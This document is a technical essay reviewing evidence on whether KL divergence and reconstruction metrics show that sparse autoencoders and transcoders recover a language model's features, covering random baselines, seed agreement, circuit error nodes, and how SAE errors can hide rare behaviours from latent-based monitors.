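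The results at different sparsities suggest a second problem, closer to the original argument about capacity. With 160 active latents, an SAE has room for both high-variance and influential content, and training on the output from the start gave no advantage over squared error. With only 20, it doesn't have room for both, and a short fine-tuning stage did worse than full end-to-end training. Karvonen suggests that this SAE may have needed more fine-tuning data or a different learning rate. But it would also need more fine-tuning if squared error had filled its limited capacity with the wrong latents, because replacing them would take longer than correcting one or two directions.

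Even the best fixes leave much of the added loss. After Karvonen's fine-tuning, 50% to 80% of it remains. Braun and colleagues removed more than 55% at layer 6 of GPT-2, but they started from SAEs with an L1 penalty, which left more room for improvement than TopK does. Some added loss is inevitable if a few dozen latents have to represent the whole residual stream, whatever the training objective. The objective view therefore explains part of the distortion. It is also compatible with the omission view, since a poor objective can cause an SAE to omit information that matters for the model's predictions.

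None of these studies compares the repaired SAEs with random errors of the same size, so the effect on Gurnee's ratio is unknown. The ratio would be hard to interpret for KL-only SAEs anyway, because their errors are very long and a random error of the same length would distort the predictions a lot. An SAE could lower its ratio by making longer errors in directions that don't affect the model's predictions, without preserving those predictions any better.

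## Whether a lower KL divergence means the SAE found the model's features

The KL divergence alone is not enough to tell whether an SAE found the model's features. It can be high even when the latents match every feature, because the SAE can still distort the predictions by getting their sizes wrong. An SAE trained to lower the KL divergence might also succeed with latents that match nothing in the model.

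Testing either inference requires knowing the true features, and nobody knows them for a language model. Most of the evidence therefore comes from artificial activations, which researchers build from features they choose. Usually no model turns these activations into predictions, so these studies can measure squared error but not KL divergence.

### Right directions, poor reconstruction

Suppose a dictionary contains the exact direction of every feature, and the encoder knows which features are active but must work out their sizes. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. If 50 features of size 1 are active, measuring how far the activation extends along one of them gives 1 plus interference from the other 49, which is typically $\sqrt{49} \times 0.036 \approx 0.25$. Each latent is then off by about 25%, and the reconstruction misses about 6% of the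 activation's squared length. An SAE with a complete dictionary can therefore leave about as much of the variance unexplained as Bloom's layer 6 SAE for GPT-2 does.

A trained encoder can do better than this, but it still makes errors. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't always recover the right sizes, even when a slower method that solves for each activation separately could. The difference between the two methods' results is called the amortisation gap.

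The proof doesn't show that wrong sizes cause most of the error in practice, and other results suggest that they don't. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the dictionaries of several SAEs but replaced their encoders with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code for each input. The SAEs still did worse than a method that used FISTA and learned its own dictionary, so their directions were also wrong. A similar replacement by Engels and colleagues, described earlier, removed only a few percent of the error on real activations. But a better encoder can't help much if the dictionary is wrong, so neither result shows how large the error would be with the right dictionary.

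A comparison of SAE designs gives a more direct counterexample. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and used two measures of how well the SAEs recovered the features. One pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarities between their directions. The other is an F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's occurrences on which the latent activates with the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present.

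Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery on both measures despite poor reconstructions. This design trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes general features into the first latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstructions but poor recovery, so choosing between the two designs by squared error would have favored the one with worse recovery.

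Even the Matryoshka SAEs peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than any of the SAEs did.

The sparsity limit can also make a perfect dictionary reconstruct activations worse than a bad one, as in the toy model of *Sparse but Wrong*. When the limit allows fewer active latents than there are active features, the perfect dictionary has to leave some features out, while the bad dictionary's mixed latents can each cover several.

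A high KL divergence shows that the reconstruction lost or distorted something the later layers respond to. That could be a feature missing from the dictionary, a feature the SAE left out on that token, or one it reconstructed at the wrong size. The KL divergence alone isn't enough to tell which happened, so a claim that the SAE has missed features needs separate evidence, such as the information about the subject that researchers found in SAE errors on the grammar task.

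### Good reconstruction, wrong features

The second inference is less reliable on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with 20 active on average. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them had matching latents, with a cosine above 0.8, for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

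In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%. Explained variance was therefore nearly useless for telling which SAE had found more features.

The low recovery figures look less dramatic when features are weighted by how often they occur, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the top 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 60% of all occurrences, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. A researcher who mostly cares about common features might be fairly happy with the TopK SAE, but it would not satisfy someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

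The test may also be harder than the problem in a real model. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, finding $k$ active features among $N$ takes a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $k \ln(N/k)$. Without the constant, this is 101 for the artificial data, which has 100 dimensions. For an SAE like Bloom's, with 50 active latents out of 25,000, it is about 311, while GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. But the TopK SAE's near-perfect score shows that recovery was possible in the simpler version, and the other designs still failed to recover the features there while reconstructing reasonably well.

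Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found one way reconstruction can improve without better features. In SynthSAEBench, they put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more. Most SAE designs then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though they recovered the true features less well. Their more flexible encoding apparently used accidental overlaps between features to approximate the input well with the wrong latents.

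The average KL divergence can also be low when the SAE is missing rare features. If a feature occurs on one token in 10,000 and omitting it raises the KL divergence on that token by 5 nats, an SAE could be missing a hundred such features and still have an average KL divergence of 0.05 nats.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, where the true features are unknown, researchers can still test whether an SAE does better than one that was prevented from learning them. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with some weights fixed at or kept near random values. One version had fixed random decoder directions, so training could only change when and how strongly each latent activated. Another had fixed random encoder directions. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

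The table gives results for a TopK variant with an average of 160 active latents. Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
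|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also patched these SAEs into the model. The versions with a fully random encoder or decoder did modestly worse on KL divergence and loss than the trained SAEs. The version with a restricted decoder came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. A KL divergence that a partly random dictionary can also achieve is poor evidence that the latents match the model's features.

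These controls are less random than they sound, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So a "restricted" latent can still learn to align substantially with a feature, but it almost certainly can't match one exactly.

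The fully random versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction. The random decoder left 43% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Training evidently helps, but an SAE can score respectably on these tests without it, so a respectable score alone is weak evidence that the SAE found the model's features.

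Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs had reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models. The latents from the random models also did about as well on automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and then tests how well the description predicts when the latent activates.

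An SAE can find a latent for a particular word even in a random transformer, because the transformer still passes on information about which tokens it received. Such a latent is easy to describe and reflects something present in the activations, but it can't be part of a computation that the model learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend random baselines and measures of how abstract the latents are.

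### What training on KL divergence finds

End-to-end SAEs are trained to lower KL divergence, so they should be especially good at finding the model's features if a low KL divergence means that an SAE has found them. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by about the same amount, 0.125 to 0.145 nats. The SAE trained on squared error used about 26,000 latents in total, the one trained only on KL divergence used about 22,000, and the one also trained to match later activations used about 15,000.

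For each latent, they then found the most similar other latent in the same dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.166 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the KL-only SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the SAE that matched later activations. Ordinary SAEs thus have more tightly clustered latents. This counts in favour of end-to-end training, because it probably means that ordinary SAEs split features more finely, making distinctions that help to reconstruct activations but matter little for the model's predictions.

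The comparison between random seeds is less favourable. A seed sets the SAE's initial weights, so two runs that differ only in seed can end up with different dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs and the SAEs that matched later activations both learned similar latents from different seeds, so the disagreement mentioned earlier is specific to the KL-only SAEs.

Some differences between the decoders of KL-only SAEs would be harmless. GPT-2's predictions barely respond to most directions, so KL-only training has little influence on the components of a latent's decoder vector along them. Two latents could therefore have the same effect on the model and still have a low cosine similarity. However, this doesn't explain why the latents of KL-only SAEs also activate on different tokens from one seed to another. If quite different dictionaries can produce the same predictions, a low KL divergence can't show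 which of them, if any, contains the features the model uses.

Karvonen found another sign of trouble using SAEBench. SAEs trained from the start on KL divergence and squared error together had about the same loss as SAEs that got only a short KL fine-tuning stage. But they scored notably lower on four tests:

- RAVEL, described above.
- Feature absorption, which checks how often specific latents take over from general ones.
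- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which switches off the latents most relevant to one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse while classifiers for related concepts don't.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and checks whether switching off the latents for gender removes the bias.

Karvonen suggests that the two kinds of SAE may have found fundamentally different latents that have similar effects on the output. The order of the training data could also be the problem. Ordinary training can shuffle activations from many texts, while KL training has to process each text in sequence, so neighbouring activations resemble each other. However, increasing the number of texts per batch from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference to the scores, which counts somewhat against this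 explanation.

Short KL fine-tuning had mixed effects. For ReLU SAEs, it substantially improved sparse probing and RAVEL but lowered SCR and TPP. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent, but SCR and TPP mostly improved and RAVEL mostly fell. ReLU SAEs may have had more to gain because they started with worse reconstructions and suffer from shrinkage. Fine-tuning lowered the loss for all of these SAEs, so a lower loss didn't reliably come with better scores.

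### Whether the tests can settle it

Karvonen's results count against the second inference only if the tests measure what they are supposed to. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several of these tests by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking scores during SAE training, and running versions of the tests on artificial data with known features.

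SCR and TPP did badly. For the artificial data, Chanin built an ideal SAE whose latents matched the first 4,096 features exactly. With 10 latents switched off, its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, SAEs that recovered the features better tended to have lower SCR scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores with 10 latents switched off had almost no correlation with how well the decoder matched the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP scores fell during training whenever 50 or more latents were switched off.

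| Test | End-to-end SAEs in Karvonen's comparison | Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Lower | Main score varies little between repeats; no check against known features |
| Feature absorption | Lower | Not included |
| TPP | Lower | Failed several checks |
| SCR | Lower | Failed several checks |

The SCR and TPP results should therefore carry little weight, whether they count for or against KL training. The RAVEL result is harder to dismiss, since repeated runs on one SAE gave almost the same main score. But RAVEL needs a language model to answer questions, such as ones about Paris, so Chanin couldn't use artificial activations to check whether a high RAVEL score goes with true features. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a restricted decoder matched the fully trained one on RAVEL, which is some reason to doubt that it does.

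Sparse probing scores tracked feature recovery better in the audit, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9 in most settings that involved features the SAE could have learned. But the version of the test with the most datasets did not reliably distinguish SAEs of similar design.

Karvonen's objection is more basic. Latents score better on these tests when they are easy to interpret, but the model's own representations may be more entangled, so an end-to-end SAE could be more faithful to the model and still score worse. This is possible but hard to believe of KL-only SAEs, because different seeds produce very different dictionaries, which can't all be the faithful one. The objection is stronger for SAEs that are also trained to match activations, either at their own layer, as in Karvonen's experiments, or at later ones.

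### Agreement between training runs

Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds is a useful test because it doesn't require knowing the true features. If an SAE recovers a fixed set of features, a second run should recover much the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

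These SAEs were trained on squared error, so the problem isn't limited to KL training. It depends on the SAE's design, since ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned more similar latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that their ordinary SAEs, which also used ReLU, learned similar latents from different seeds. Using more latents reduced the overlap, and training for longer increased it.

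A more charitable reading is that the model has far more features than any one SAE can hold, and each run finds a different sample of real ones. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs and found that about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature were equally likely to be found, a 42% overlap between two runs would leave only about $0.58^8 \approx 1\%$ unmatched.

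So the simplest version of the sampling explanation is wrong. Some latents turn up in nearly every run and others in almost none. The rare latents could be real features that training seldom finds, or accidents of one run. Many have clear descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But Heap and colleagues' results with random models are a reason not to treat a clear description as proof that a latent is a real feature.

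Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds also takes much longer to develop than good reconstruction. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving within 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between TopK decoders from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, until the average cosine similarity between best-matching features reached 0.73.

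Agreement scores need a random baseline, because a latent compared with many random directions will resemble one of them by chance. In Liu's small transformer, a score of 0.73 was 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. A high score early in training can also be misleading. When Liu restarted latents that had stopped activating, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts.

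*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case. With limited computation, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. Longer training brought the decoder directions closer together, but agreement about when latents activate and what they do lagged behind. For vision models, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that matching latents by direction or by the images that activate them ranked training methods the same way. The choice of matching method may therefore matter less when the goal is only to compare training methods.

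Latents found in every run aren't necessarily features. Squared error favors merging features that occur together in every run, so different runs could learn the same wrong latent. Differences between runs are more informative, because they show that reconstruction quality doesn't determine the dictionary.

### An experiment that would separate the inferences

The missing experiment would measure KL divergence and feature recovery in the same model. Models trained on board games are good candidates because researchers can list properties of the board, such as whether there is a knight on F3. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses models of chess and Othello. One of its scores, coverage, measures how well the best latent for each property detects it. A score of 1 means every listed property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

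To test whether a high KL divergence implies missing features, researchers could start with a dictionary that contains all the known features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* shows how to build such dictionaries for specific tasks, using knowledge of the relevant concepts. Researchers could then delete some latents and leave the others exact, or keep every latent and add errors to the sizes of their activations. If both kinds of damage can produce the same KL divergence, researchers can't tell from its value which one occurred. They might still be able to tell from how the divergence varies across tokens, since deleting a latent should cause damage only where its feature is active.

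To test whether a low KL divergence means an SAE has found the model's features, researchers could train SAEs on the same game model with squared error, with KL divergence alone, with KL divergence plus error in later activations, and with a random decoder and an encoder trained on KL divergence. A low KL divergence would be good evidence that an SAE had found the features if it went with high coverage across all of these SAEs. If the SAE with the random decoder had a low KL divergence but poor coverage, the inference would fail.

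Board properties are features that people find natural, but the model may use others. Researchers would also need to edit each property in the model's activations and check that the model's predicted moves change accordingly. It would take less work to attach a small fixed network to the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench and have it make predictions from only half of the features. Researchers would then know exactly which features the network uses. They would have to score recovery on that half alone, because an SAE that ignored the other half could have a KL divergence of zero and still score poorly on the benchmark's usual measures.

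## How much distortion interpretability work can tolerate

Patching in an SAE changes the model's predictions whether or not its latents match features, and researchers disagree about how much of that change matters. In the 2024 post on SAE errors, Gurnee took the strict view that a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens. A commenter wasn't sure that SAEs need to be so faithful, because some of the differences may be noise that nobody needs to explain. The SAE has probably lost something interesting if patching makes the correct next token much less likely, but that is less clear if patching only moves probability among other tokens. Still, the commenter was torn, because researchers may also want to explain cases where the model is confidently wrong.

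Gurnee replied that the KL divergence is a good compromise because it mostly ignores tokens to which the original model gave low probability. Gurnee also agreed that some of the remaining change could be noise, and saw this as a reason to find good baselines for the noise floor.

The weighting in KL divergence discounts unlikely tokens, but it doesn't discount wrong ones. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% probability, a change to that probability counts in full. That seems right for anyone trying to explain the model, mistakes included. The noise floor is harder to choose, because isotropic noise and mixtures of activations give quite different floors for an error of the same size.

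Commenters on Bloom's release of the GPT-2 SAEs had a related disagreement. One would not trust latents to be the model's own variables unless the SAE preserved performance across all kinds of text, because almost anything reconstructs well on a narrow enough sample. For a single token, one could call the activation itself the only "feature" and get a perfect score, but that explanation would be useless on any other token. A researcher replied that monitoring, steering and explaining narrow tasks don't require low loss on all text, and that explanations of narrow tasks have held up fairly well on adversarial examples.

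The disagreement is partly about how language models work internally. The first reader expects a model to reuse a limited set of general algorithms, so explanations of different tasks should fit together. The second thinks it plausible that even the best models combine a huge number of crude heuristics, in which case a correct explanation of one task could have little to do with how the model performs others.

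### Loss as lost training compute

An increase of 0.1 nats means little to most people, so some researchers convert it into training compute. They ask how much less compute would have produced an unpatched model with the same loss as the patched one. Suppose loss falls with training compute $C$ according to

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If patching raises the loss from $L$ to $L + \Delta$, the equivalent fraction of the original compute is

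$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - L_\infty}{L + \Delta - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With illustrative values of $L_\infty = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, an increase of 0.11 nats from a loss of 2.94 makes a model equivalent to one trained with 57% of the compute. The same increase from a loss of 2.00 makes it equivalent to one trained with 12%, because better models need far more compute for each reduction in loss. A fixed delta loss is therefore more serious in a stronger model.

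One commenter estimated that patching a good SAE into the residual stream usually leaves a model performing as if it had trained on less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. The best result the commenter knew of was 10%, for the SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Another reader compared a loss increase of 0.3 nats, slightly more than the largest in Bloom's table, to the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Bloom thought the comparison was probably about right but noted that the text and tokenizers differ.

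The conversion is a useful check on a figure like "99% loss recovered", but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages because they depend heavily on the assumed curve. With $L_\infty = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the 12% above becomes 34%. Researchers also rarely have a suitable curve for the model they are studying. A patched model may not resemble a weaker one, either. It could be nearly intact on most text and useless at one task, whereas a model trained with less compute would probably be somewhat worse at many things. Several people in these discussions suggested talking to the patched model, or testing it on school and university subjects, to see what it has lost.

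### Error nodes in circuits

A circuit is a part of the model's computation that produces some behaviour, drawn as a graph of causes and effects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) builds such graphs from SAE latents. Because the latents don't add up to the whole activation, each graph also needs a node for the reconstruction error.

To find the important nodes, the researchers compare two prompts, such as one about "the teacher" and one about "the teachers", and choose a score $m$, such as how strongly the model prefers "have" to "has". A node's effect is the change in $m$ when its value from the second prompt replaces its value in the first. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they can estimate the effect from a gradient:

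$$\text{effect of } a \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}})$$

This works for both latents and error nodes. A researcher can label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, but an error node is a whole vector with no label. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, error nodes often carry a non-trivial share of causal influence in circuits, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

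Marks and colleagues set everything outside a circuit to its average value and score the circuit's "faithfulness" on the same scale as the verb-agreement experiment described earlier, where 1 matches the full model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpret have a faithfulness of only 0.21, and that removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupts the model. So even a well-labelled circuit may depend on parts of the model that nobody has explained.

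Average faithfulness can also be misleading. In the verb-agreement experiment, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833. But faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the difference between the full model's score and the averaged model's score, which is close to zero on sentences where the model hardly prefers either verb. If the full model scores 0.5, the averaged model 0.4 and the circuit 1.4, faithfulness is 10. After the researchers removed sentences where the difference was this small, the average fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the others.

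### Replacement models

A stricter test replaces parts of the model at every layer without adding the reconstruction errors back in. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) did this by replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million latents, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

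The researchers kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, which contains many tokens that are easy to predict. Still, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, and small errors can compound from layer to layer.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back and keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. The output then matches exactly, but it would match even with a useless transcoder, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Two scores measure how much they supply. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt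 rather than to error nodes. If a chain has five steps and each gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

Recent results look much like this example. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for Qwen3-8B, averaged over 100 prompts. For the smaller GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives about 0.95 and 0.8. These scores don't measure how often a replacement model without error nodes would give the right answer. For that, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still cites the figure of about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only on a small set of prompts for one kind of task.

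Error nodes can also make a graph look better than it is. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model's weights and kept using a transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06.

Removing the errors entirely would not guarantee a correct circuit either. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes a case where the original model takes two steps and a cross-layer transcoder reproduces its output perfectly in one. The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it needs fewer active latents. Researchers can look for such problems by changing a latent and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later in the original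 model and the transcoder-based model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Better reconstruction doesn't always give a better replacement model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction to the output. In Gemma 3 4B, this gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite a substantially higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Adding more terms to the correction lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

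I think the comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders, because the correction for the neurons was trained partly on KL divergence. A simple linear correction also helped Karvonen's SAEs, so transcoders might benefit from one too.

Some researchers accept a looser standard. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, without error terms. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures and small objects. The paper calls this "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". That is probably true for studying a circuit that controls composition, but not one that controls texture.

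### When the average improves and one behaviour gets worse

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* contains a direct example of this problem in a language model. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. In each pair, one SAE had the usual squared-error objective, and the other also had to preserve what linear readouts could recover from the activations. The two SAEs in a pair started with the same weights and trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order.

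Deshpande patched each SAE into the model on 2,048 sequences of web text and then on 2,048 prompts that test indirect objects. After a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary". The original model is right on 99.66% of these prompts. The table compares the new SAE with the ordinary one in each pair.

| Pair | KL divergence on web text, new ÷ ordinary | Squared error, new ÷ ordinary | Change in indirect-object accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
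|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9905 | 0.9975 | −2.39 (−3.22 to −1.61) |
| 2 | 0.9744 | 0.9967 | −0.88 (−1.56 to −0.20) |
| 3 | 0.9777 | 0.9988 | −1.51 (−2.20 to −0.88) |

Deshpande set out to check that the new SAE's KL divergence was no more than 1% higher. It was 1% to 2.6% lower, and the squared error was slightly lower too. Someone choosing between the SAEs on these figures would pick the new one and get a model that is worse at identifying indirect objects. The differences are small and come from one layer of one small model, but they are in the same direction in all three pairs.

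Averaging KL divergence over web text can easily hide damage to a rare behaviour. Suppose the average is 0.200 nats and one position in 1,000 depends on the behaviour. If the KL divergence at those positions rises by 1 nat, the average rises by 0.001 nats. A 1% reduction everywhere else lowers it by 0.002 nats, so the average still falls.

Accuracy and KL divergence measure different things at a single position. If a model gives two names probabilities of 52% and 48%, swapping those probabilities changes its answer but produces a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. Lowering the correct name from 99% to 70% produces a KL divergence of 0.31 nats and leaves the answer the same. A researcher studying one behaviour should therefore measure both accuracy and KL divergence on prompts that involve it.

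### Labelling, search and monitoring

A researcher can label latents, search for texts that activate them, or use them to monitor a model without patching in the reconstruction. There is little evidence that a lower KL divergence makes latents better for these purposes.

Informal experiments suggest that a rough reconstruction is enough for some distinctions. In the discussion under Bloom's release, one researcher described patching in only the few strongest latents and checking which name an attention head attended to. Three latents were enough for the head to attend to "Mary" rather than "John", but distinguishing "Mary" from "Martha" took more. Another researcher found that the ten strongest latents of an SAE with an L0 of 50 worked better on a task, and seemed easier to interpret, than an SAE with an L0 of 10.

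Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that components that make a more faithful replacement model can be less useful for search. They checked whether the best latent or neuron for each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", responded to that pair. For 75.6% of the pairs, the transcoder latent was active on the right pair in the text that activated it most strongly. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though pruned neurons made the better replacement model. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, however, neurons did as well as transcoders or better in all eight models.

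If the information that reveals a dangerous behaviour is in the SAE's reconstruction error, a monitor that reads only the latents can't detect the behaviour, however low the average KL divergence is. A classifier trained on the original activations could still use that information. The latent-only monitor can still be worth running if other safeguards catch what it misses, so a sensible test is to run it on known examples of the behaviour and count the misses.

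Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks in its *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* and gave SAE research a lower priority. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says the team now judges its work by measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems.
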